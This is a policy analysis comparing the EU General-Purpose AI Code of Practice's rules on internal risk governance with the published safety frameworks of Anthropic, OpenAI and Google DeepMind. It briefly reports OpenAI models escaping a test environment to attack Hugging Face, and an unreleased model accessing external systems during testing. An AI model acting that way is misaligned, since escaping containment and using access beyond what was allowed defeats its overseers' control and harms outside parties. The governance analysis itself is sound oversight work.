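# The EU Code of Practice's internal governance rules compared with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

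## What the Code requires of a company's internal governance

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers of AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers how a company divides responsibility for severe risks: what the board supervises, which executives manage the risk, who monitors them, and who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code. Each had published a safety policy before the Code existed, so the Code's rules can be compared with the companies' own.

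### Legal standing

A general-purpose AI model is one that can serve many purposes, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. The AI Act places duties on every provider of such models and further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

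The Act is much less clear about how they should do this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" on the point and presents the Code as supplying the missing detail. The Act contains almost nothing on internal governance. Article 55 does not mention boards or risk officers, and recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions accountability and governance processes only as an example of a risk management policy. Nearly all the detail about who should do what inside a company therefore comes from the Code.

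The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 of the Act apply whether or not a company signs. The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed just the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Code also informs how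 the Commission assesses the alternatives used by companies that do not sign, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

Adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the chapter's first objective in the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that appear in the EU's Official Journal, confer a legal presumption of conformity, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The Commission could therefore find that a company breached Article 55 even if it had followed the Code closely. That seems unlikely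 without some specific failure, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed the Code as an adequate tool.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this grace period as time for providers to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers.

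### Working Group 4 and the company frameworks

Four working groups drafted the Code. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a fellow at Stanford University, chaired Working Group 4. Its vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

The final text does not label any commitment as the work of a particular group. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which appeared on 11 March 2025, comes close. It gives Working Group 4's subject as "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk", and nine of its sixteen safety and security commitments, II.8 to II.16, stand under a heading with nearly the same words. They cover:

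- reports on each model's risks
- assessments of whether the company's safety framework is adequate
- the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk
- independent external assessors
- serious incident reporting
- protection of staff against retaliation
- notifications to the AI Office
- documentation
- public transparency

The attribution is an inference from matching titles, and the chairs said the groups worked closely together. The inference is fairly safe for II.10, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", which became Commitment 8 under the same name.

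Companies had started on this before the EU did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three documents set out which dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do when a model approaches them. Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to develop internal governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, subjects that Commitment 8 of the Code covers in more detail. The Code's third draft cites the Seoul text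 in a note on disclosing how outsiders influence a company's decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks substantially. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025, Google DeepMind a third in September 2025 and Anthropic a third in February 2026.

### Who holds which responsibility

Measure 8.1, in Commitment 8, requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It lists four. Risk oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. Risk ownership means managing the risk itself, including the response to serious incidents. Risk support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and monitoring their work. Risk assurance means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate. The Code introduces the list with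 "includes", and its glossary defines "including" as marking a minimum, so a company can add responsibilities but cannot drop any of these four.

The signatory then allocates these responsibilities across five levels:

1. the part of the management body that supervises the executives (typically the board), or else a council or similar body that is independent and suited to the task
2. the management body in its executive function
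3. the operational teams concerned
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if available
5. external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, if available

A company must allocate responsibilities in a way that suits its structure and complexity, which gives it considerable discretion. The words "if available" add to that discretion, but they fit poorly with the list of responsibilities. A signatory must provide for internal assurance, yet the measure does not clearly require it to have an internal audit department. A company without one must still name someone to carry out internal assurance.

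"Management body" is a term from European company law that fits American companies imperfectly. The Code's glossary defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that both runs the company and supervises those who run it. Some countries split these roles between two boards. In an American corporation, the board of directors supervises, and most senior managers do not sit on it. The Code's examples of people in the executive function include a Head of Research, a Head of Product and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", so the sensible reading is that senior managers count as part of that function whether or not they sit on a formal organ.

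Companies that want more certainty can use the presumption of fulfilment, under which a signatory counts as meeting Measure 8.1 if it adopts every arrangement on a list, as appropriate to the risks of its models. Small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" get lighter terms, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are far too big to qualify.

| Responsibility | Arrangement that counts as meeting the measure | Lighter terms for small firms |
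|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may hold primary responsibility |
| Risk ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, and who delegate to operational managers | None |
| Risk support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive; the text does not repeat the bar on running research or products |
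| Risk assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent, and from outside reviewers as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the company's risk management, for example by approving the assessment of its framework |

The design resembles the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which the Code's third draft named as one way to satisfy the measure. In that model, the people who run the business are responsible for its risks, a second group monitors those risks, and independent auditors check both groups. Under the Code's list, the head of research is responsible for the risks that research creates, and remains so even though the chief risk officer provides support and monitoring. A company departs from the list if it gives the whole job to a separate safety department, or if its only risk monitor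 also runs model development.

A company can depart from the list without breaching the Code, but it then loses the presumption and has to satisfy the AI Office that its own arrangement does what Measure 8.1 requires. Following the list establishes only that the company has met one measure of the Code, and even adherence to the entire Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 55. The glossary also gives the qualifier "as appropriate" some force by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a board committee that never meets would be unlikely to pass.

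Measure 8.1 does not give any of these people a veto, so a chief risk officer could hold every responsibility on the list and still have no power to stop a release. Commitment 4 covers whether a model's risks are acceptable and whether the company may go ahead with it.

### How the Commission's study interprets Measure 8.1

These open points help explain why the EU Publications Office issued the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026. Its listed author is the directorate-general that includes the AI Office. The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It treats the measure as requiring companies both to define and to allocate all four responsibilities, and links this to the separate duty to describe the allocation in a document for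 the regulator.

The study interprets the provisions in the usual way, by looking at the plain meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have practical effect), and notes where the three measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. The study bases its recommendations on this analysis, with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

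The two principles can conflict. Proportionality seems to favour a company whose structure does not match the Code's list, while *effet utile* counts against responsibilities that exist only on paper. For the largest developers, the conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the Code's recitals tie proportionality to the size of the risk, and companies with the most capable models can therefore rely on it least. Another recital calls for interpretation in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The study's recommendations do not bind signatories, but ignoring a checklist from the AI Office's parent department would be risky.

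### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds a responsibility under Measure 8.1, and the resources must be appropriate to the risks. It lists four kinds: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and a monitoring team that has to compete with product teams for it may test too late or too little. The measure sets no amounts, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had fallen short.

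Measure 8.3 is softer again. Signatories promote a "healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The text offers seven indicators of such a culture:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff
- staff can communicate openly about risk decisions and challenge them
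- incentives and sufficient independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find
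- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true

All seven indicators are only examples, with "and/or" before the last, so a signatory that never surveyed its staff would not be in breach for that reason alone. The indicator on retaliation is also only an example, although it reads like a prohibition. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the Code leaves untouched, gives whistleblowers firmer protection. The chairs and vice-chairs did not think existing law was enough, and on the day of publication they urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for disclosures about AI that allowed anonymous communication.

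### What the AI Office gets to see

To make Commitment 8 easier to supervise, Commitment 1 requires every signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility under Commitment 8. The company must confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A framework is confirmed when it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The Code does not specify who must approve the framework, but it requires the framework to explain how the company determines that an update is confirmed.

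Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to keep its framework up to date. The company must assess the framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident or a near miss can provide those grounds. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the coming 12 months, and whether the company has followed it. It must also describe any lapses and the reasons for them, and include a plan to correct them if there is a risk of more. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. For example, a company that moved risk oversight from a board committee to an executive would have to record the move and give its reasons.

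Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirmation. The measure does not mention the assessment, where a company would disclose that it had broken its own rules. The AI Office can still ask for it, because Measure 10.1 has signatories keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can provide evidence on request.

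Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The policies on the companies' websites may therefore differ from the documents the AI Office holds. For example, the filed version may name a head of internal audit even if the published policy does not.

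## How the three companies' arrangements measure up

Anthropic's published arrangements come closest to the Code's list. OpenAI has a board committee with real power, but it is less clear who manages risk there and who monitors the managers. Google DeepMind publishes too little for an outsider to judge. None of the three has publicly shown that it meets every part of Commitment 8.

### The documents in force

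Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a replacement in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. The April 2025 version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cited it in rating the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

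OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, matters more for the Code because it is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. It also serves as the company's framework under California's law on frontier AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

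Anthropic also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the Californian law. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves any legal duties that go beyond it to documents of this kind, so Anthropic may address elsewhere a point that the policy omits. In the table, "silent" means only that the company's published governance provisions do not cover the point.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
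|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust; probably fits the Code's list | Board's Safety and Security Committee, plus the board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes; probably fits | Unspecified "governance bodies"; an earlier version named three councils |
| Risk ownership | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; silent on heads of research and product | OpenAI Leadership decides; senior staff lead on each type of risk | Silent on who holds it |
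| Risk support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer; fits only if the officer does not run research or products | Safety Advisory Group advises; the head of safety may be the monitor | Legal, compliance and safety reviews; silent on who leads them |
| Risk assurance | Roughly annual outside review of procedure; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases | Outside audits of security; legal and compliance reviews of the rest | Review of the framework at least once a year; silent on auditors |
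| Resources | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "sufficient resources" | Frontier Governance Framework covers them only for information security | Silent |
| Risk culture | Anonymous reporting, quarterly board updates, wide access to Risk Reports; more specific than the Code | Staff can report concerns and read summaries of the advisory group's findings | Silent |

### Risk oversight

The Code's list assigns oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body. Anthropic splits it between the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The full board is not a committee, so Anthropic's fit with the list depends mainly on whether the Trust counts as a suitable independent body.

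The Trust's position became stronger in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic's regular account of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trustees regularly.

However, the board and the Trust usually learn of decisions after they are made. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, then share their decision with both bodies. Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. Under the version of the policy in force in 2025, decisions went to the board and the Trust before the company moved forward, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compared company frameworks with the Code. The current policy requires their explicit approval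 only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on its models adding little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Measure 8.1 does not require prior approval, so the arrangement probably still complies, but supervisors who learn of a decision afterwards have less chance to change it.

OpenAI has a clearer structure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI Leadership accepts or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which closely matches the board committee on the Code's list, oversees these decisions. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, as the Future of Life Institute noted. By April 2025, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired the committee and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sat on it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official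 steps down abruptly*.

The Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight "for EU purposes" to a different body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, because the Irish company provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. But the framework gives the Irish board no stated power over a release. The board's only specific task is to oversee material updates to the framework, which also go to the Safety and Security Committee. If the AI Office looked at the Irish board alone, it could reasonably doubt whether a subsidiary's directors supervise decisions that the parent company's leaders make, so OpenAI would do better to rely on the committee.

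Google DeepMind used to publish more about its governance than it does now. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named three bodies that might approve the response when a model neared a dangerous capability: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company implemented the framework. The governance section of version 3.1 names no council. Before an external release, or a high-risk internal one, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework.

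The councils may well still exist, but even the older text would not show that Google has an oversight body. A council of executives that approves releases is making management decisions, not overseeing them. Google may have a separate body that does, but the framework does not identify one.

### Risk ownership

None of the three frameworks clearly gives ownership to the executives whose research or products create the risk, as the Code's list does.

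At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow. The CEO is in charge of both research and products, so the AI Office could accept this as risk ownership at the top of the company. The policy gives no equivalent responsibility to the heads of research or product, and it doesn't describe delegation to operational managers, which the Code also lists.

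OpenAI's advisory group can recommend anything from approving a release to further testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The arrangements below that level are disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and had given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

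On either account, a senior person leads on each of these risks, which helps accountability. Whether that person is a risk owner in the Code's sense depends on which part of the company they work in. A leader in a team that builds models would fit the Code's list well, but one in a safety department would fit only if the executives who run research and products were also responsible for the risks they create. The reporting line to Jain suggests that these leaders work in a safety department.

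Google DeepMind's framework states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". This nearly repeats the wording of Measure 8.1 and does not explain how the company meets it. A review by a GovAI staff member, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin". The reviewer could not tell from it who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Markus Anderljung, a former vice-chair of Working Group 4, gave feedback on a draft of the review, but the views are the reviewer's own.

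### Risk support and monitoring

The Code's list calls for a monitoring executive who does not also run research or products. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, oversees its implementation, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of possible breaches. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models.

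Anthropic's policy does not bar that officer from also leading research. Version 3.4 does not name the officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If Kaplan still holds both posts, whether he meets the independence condition depends on what he does as chief science officer. He probably meets it if he only advises on scientific questions, but if the research teams report to him, he is also leading research.

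If the officer does run research, Anthropic needs another executive to do the monitoring. Otherwise, it would lose the presumption of fulfilment for Measure 8.1, although that is not in itself a breach. The policy mentions one possible candidate, an executive outside the officer's reporting line who can receive reports of breaches, but monitoring is a much bigger job than receiving reports.

Anthropic could make a decent case to the AI Office for its arrangement. An officer with authority over research understands the models and can stop work on them quickly, and the Trust and outside reviewers provide some independent scrutiny. The case against seems stronger the more the officer's own teams were involved in building the model. The officer would then judge whether their teams' work was safe to release, and the other checks mostly apply after that decision. The officer's power to approve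 releases makes this worse, because it looks more like ownership than monitoring. Anthropic could remove the doubt by appointing a monitor with no role in research or products.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group performs much of a monitor's role by reviewing evidence about capabilities and safeguards, but the Code's list requires an executive in that role, not a group. OpenAI also did not identify the group's members when it published the framework in April 2025, so outsiders could not check whether any of them ran research or products.

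Jain, the head of safety, may be a better fit, and would meet the condition if the research leaders who report to Jain only test for dangerous capabilities and design protections. If some of them also develop those capabilities, OpenAI has the same problem as Anthropic. The Frontier Governance Framework does not settle this. It lists a Head of Preparedness, a Head of Safety Systems and a Chief Compliance Officer among those who may propose changes to it, but does not describe their duties in monitoring risk.

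Google DeepMind refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". These reviews could amount to good monitoring, but the governance section does not identify an executive responsible for them, so an outsider cannot check whether the independence condition is met.

### Risk assurance

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its risk management about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures and expressly excludes "substantive outcomes", so a company could pass by following every step of a poor procedure. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews, but its policy does not mention an internal audit department or require the annual reviewer to report to the board.

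The external review of Risk Reports is closer to what the Code means by assurance. Reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They see nearly all of each report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential information.

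Anthropic must hold such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall assessment. Otherwise, Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular external review, which it describes as an experiment. The Trust's power to request reviews is therefore important, because the Trust can use it to make them routine.

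OpenAI's outside assurance is strongest on information security, where auditors test its controls against established standards. For the rest of its risk management, the Frontier Governance Framework provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months. The legal department oversees updates to the framework and decides which factors to include in the assessment, so it would be reviewing a process it helps to run. The framework does not mention a head of internal audit. Outside experts may contribute, but OpenAI does not commit to asking them.

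Google DeepMind assesses at least once a year whether its framework is suitable and whether the company has followed it, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that either has been "materially undermined". These terms closely follow Measure 1.3 of the Code. Sending the results to governance bodies provides some assurance, but the framework does not specify those bodies, who carries out the assessment, or whether the assessors are independent of the teams concerned.

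### Resources and risk culture

The published frameworks contain little about resources. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Measure 8.2 gives that oversight to the management body, so Anthropic's arrangement matches the measure if the officer belongs to its senior management. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions allocating resources only in connection with information security, and Google DeepMind's governance section does not mention resources.

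The resources a company commits to safety are better evidence than its promise that they will be sufficient. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. These are substantial commitments, but OpenAI made them after a serious failure, and the Code requires appropriate resources before a failure occurs.

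On culture, Anthropic goes further than the Code's examples. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and have a choice of recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect the reporter from retaliation, and it updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. A separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which Anthropic (2026) made public in March 2026, added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

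At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. The group that sees the full report is still large enough to make it difficult for management to hide a bad assessment from the whole company.

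OpenAI lets employees read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits, and its Raising Concerns Policy covers possible breaches of the framework. In the same 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal reporting or protection against retaliation in Google DeepMind's framework. The governance section that Google DeepMind added in 2026 does not mention them either. Given Google's size, it probably has general company policies on both that the framework leaves out.

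### The contractor conversations

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its filters against biological misuse had been off for contractor conversations for about 11 months. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to maintaining such filters but allows exemptions for trusted users, so a proper check would have had to cover both whether the filters worked and which users they skipped.

The first responsibility lay with the risk owners, the executives in charge of the systems that the contractors used. But the people responsible for risk support and monitoring should have caught the problem, because their job is to find what the owners miss. Regularly comparing the company's list of exemptions with the live system would probably have revealed the gap within weeks. Anthropic also describes the protections on its models in its Risk Reports, so the people drafting the first one had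 a good reason to check that those protections were working. That report came out in February 2026, probably while the filters were off.

Assurance was the next safeguard, but the annual outside review might have missed the gap even if it had taken place during those 11 months, because reviewers of procedures do not have to test filters. The board and the Trust were the least likely to notice the gap because they depend on what others tell them.

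Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly itself, which is to its credit, particularly as its policy requires it to tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk but leaves public notice optional. The disclosure does not show that the monitoring worked. If a scheduled check found the problem after 11 months, that would suggest monitoring was too infrequent, whereas if an employee reported it, that would suggest the reporting channels had made up for a failure of monitoring. The AI Office can ask Anthropic how the problem was found. The lapse may also have obliged Anthropic to assess its framework early under Measure 1.3.

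## Whether the Code raised the bar or wrote down existing practice

The Code partly wrote down existing practice and partly raised the bar. Before July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published much of what it calls for on release decisions and board oversight. The Code went further on independent monitoring and internal audit, and it gave a regulator the means to check compliance. Its basic design, which separates the people who take risks from the people who check them, came from outside the AI industry.

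### The case that it codified practice

On this view, the final Code contains little that is new, because leading companies had already published most of its elements and the drafters worked from what those companies did.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which appeared the day after the Code. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards (the technical summaries that companies publish with their models). For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

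That is a lot of precedent, but it is weaker evidence about governance than it looks because the result pools all sixteen commitments. It could hold even if hardly any company had published anything about a chief risk officer or a head of internal audit. The result also doesn't show that any single company had the full set, since a different five companies could count for each measure. A relevant quote can also contain little detail. Google DeepMind's current statement that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" would probably count as precedent for Measure 8.1, although it names nobody. Stelling and colleagues did not claim more than this, and they did not judge legal compliance or the merits of the Code and the companies' policies.

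The drafters looked at company practice. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "industry best practice" and the experience of providers among its sources, and the chairs and vice-chairs ran workshops for providers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's framework was the first, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026.

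The Code can ask for something new even if it draws on existing policies, because a standard that combines the best parts of several companies' policies is stricter than any one of them. A company with a strong board committee but no anonymous reporting channel would have to add one, even if a competitor has had such a channel for years.

### The case that it raised the bar

The opposing argument is that if no company had all the arrangements, and none was accountable to a regulator for them, then the Code demanded more than the industry was already doing.

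In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the public policies of eight companies with the Code's measures on decision-making, monitoring, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. xAI had designated risk owners but identified no body to oversee or monitor them. Meta left release decisions to a leadership team without making clear who was on it.

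Audit was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI required security audits, and Anthropic also had a yearly procedural review. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and Meta and xAI did not mention it. None of the eight companies had publicly described a role like the assurance role the Code lists.

The comparison came out four months after the Code, but the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that the institute used dated from the spring of 2025, so it fairly reflects those two companies' practice just before the final text. It is less reliable for Google DeepMind, because the institute combined a framework from September 2025 with entries from an older version. It also covers only what companies published, and any of them could have had an internal auditor without disclosing it.

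The institute's AI Safety Index is a poor guide to internal governance because its overall grades also reflect matters such as current harms. No company received more than a C+ overall in the winter 2025 edition.

The claim about the regulator is easier to establish. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made in Seoul, and they could rewrite their own frameworks without explaining the changes to anyone. A signatory to the Code must now file its framework, record the reasons for each update and produce evidence on request.

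The Code's measures on resources and risk culture set no amounts and rely on examples, so a company could plausibly comply by describing whatever it already has. The list for Measure 8.1 is harder to satisfy this way, because even Anthropic may not meet the condition that the monitoring executive be independent of research and products.

### The case that it borrowed from other industries

The drafters may instead have taken their model from industries with longer experience of severe risk. Banks have long separated risk-taking, monitoring and audit. The Three Lines Model makes the same separation, and the Code's third draft named it as one way to comply. The Commission's study of Commitment 8 also found parallels with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Titles such as chief risk officer and head of internal audit are common in finance but largely absent from AI companies'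 frameworks.

This account fits the details of Measure 8.1 better than the codification argument does. It also supports the view that the Code raised the bar, because roles borrowed from banking were mostly new to AI companies.

The borrowed governance model may not work as well in AI companies. A bank's auditors can rely on accounting standards and long records of losses, but an AI company's auditors have no agreed test of whether an AI model's risks are acceptable, and may have trouble finding qualified help. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that broader outside review of its Risk Reports is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help to create such organisations by committing to work with them. That seems right, and the Code could also help by giving every large developer a reason to hire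 outside reviewers. Until such organisations exist, a company could fill every role on the list and still get little assurance.

### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, and the final text has 10. The drafters merged several commitments, and some became weaker in the process.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
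|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against staff | A separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, with a yearly reminder of the AI Office's mailbox for such reports, if one exists | An example of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3, alongside a yearly reminder of the company's own whistleblower policy |
| External assessment | A separate commitment to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk before release, unless the model is sufficiently safe, and to facilitate further outside assessment afterwards | Part of the rules on model evaluation, with exceptions for models that are as safe as a comparable model and for companies that search but cannot find a qualified evaluator |
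| Allocation of responsibility | A separate commitment covering responsibilities, resources and risk culture | Commitment 8, which covers the same three subjects and adds a list of arrangements that count as meeting Measure 8.1 |

Protection from retaliation clearly became weaker, because the draft promised it and the final text only gives it as an example. External assessment remained but became narrower. The draft covered assessments of systemic risk "including model evaluations", whereas the final text by Samwald and colleagues concentrates on the evaluations. An outside evaluator can therefore test a model without reviewing the company's reasoning about what the results mean. The allocation of responsibility stayed almost the same, and the new list made it more precise.

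Companies still objected to the result. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Neither singled out the rules on who holds which responsibility, which may help explain why those rules changed so little.

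Other participants thought the drafters had already conceded too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of Working Group 4, told the AI Office that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP's main concerns were transparency and fundamental rights, and it complained that the draft dramatically limited what providers had to disclose. The final text did not remove that concern, since it requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on each model's risks, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

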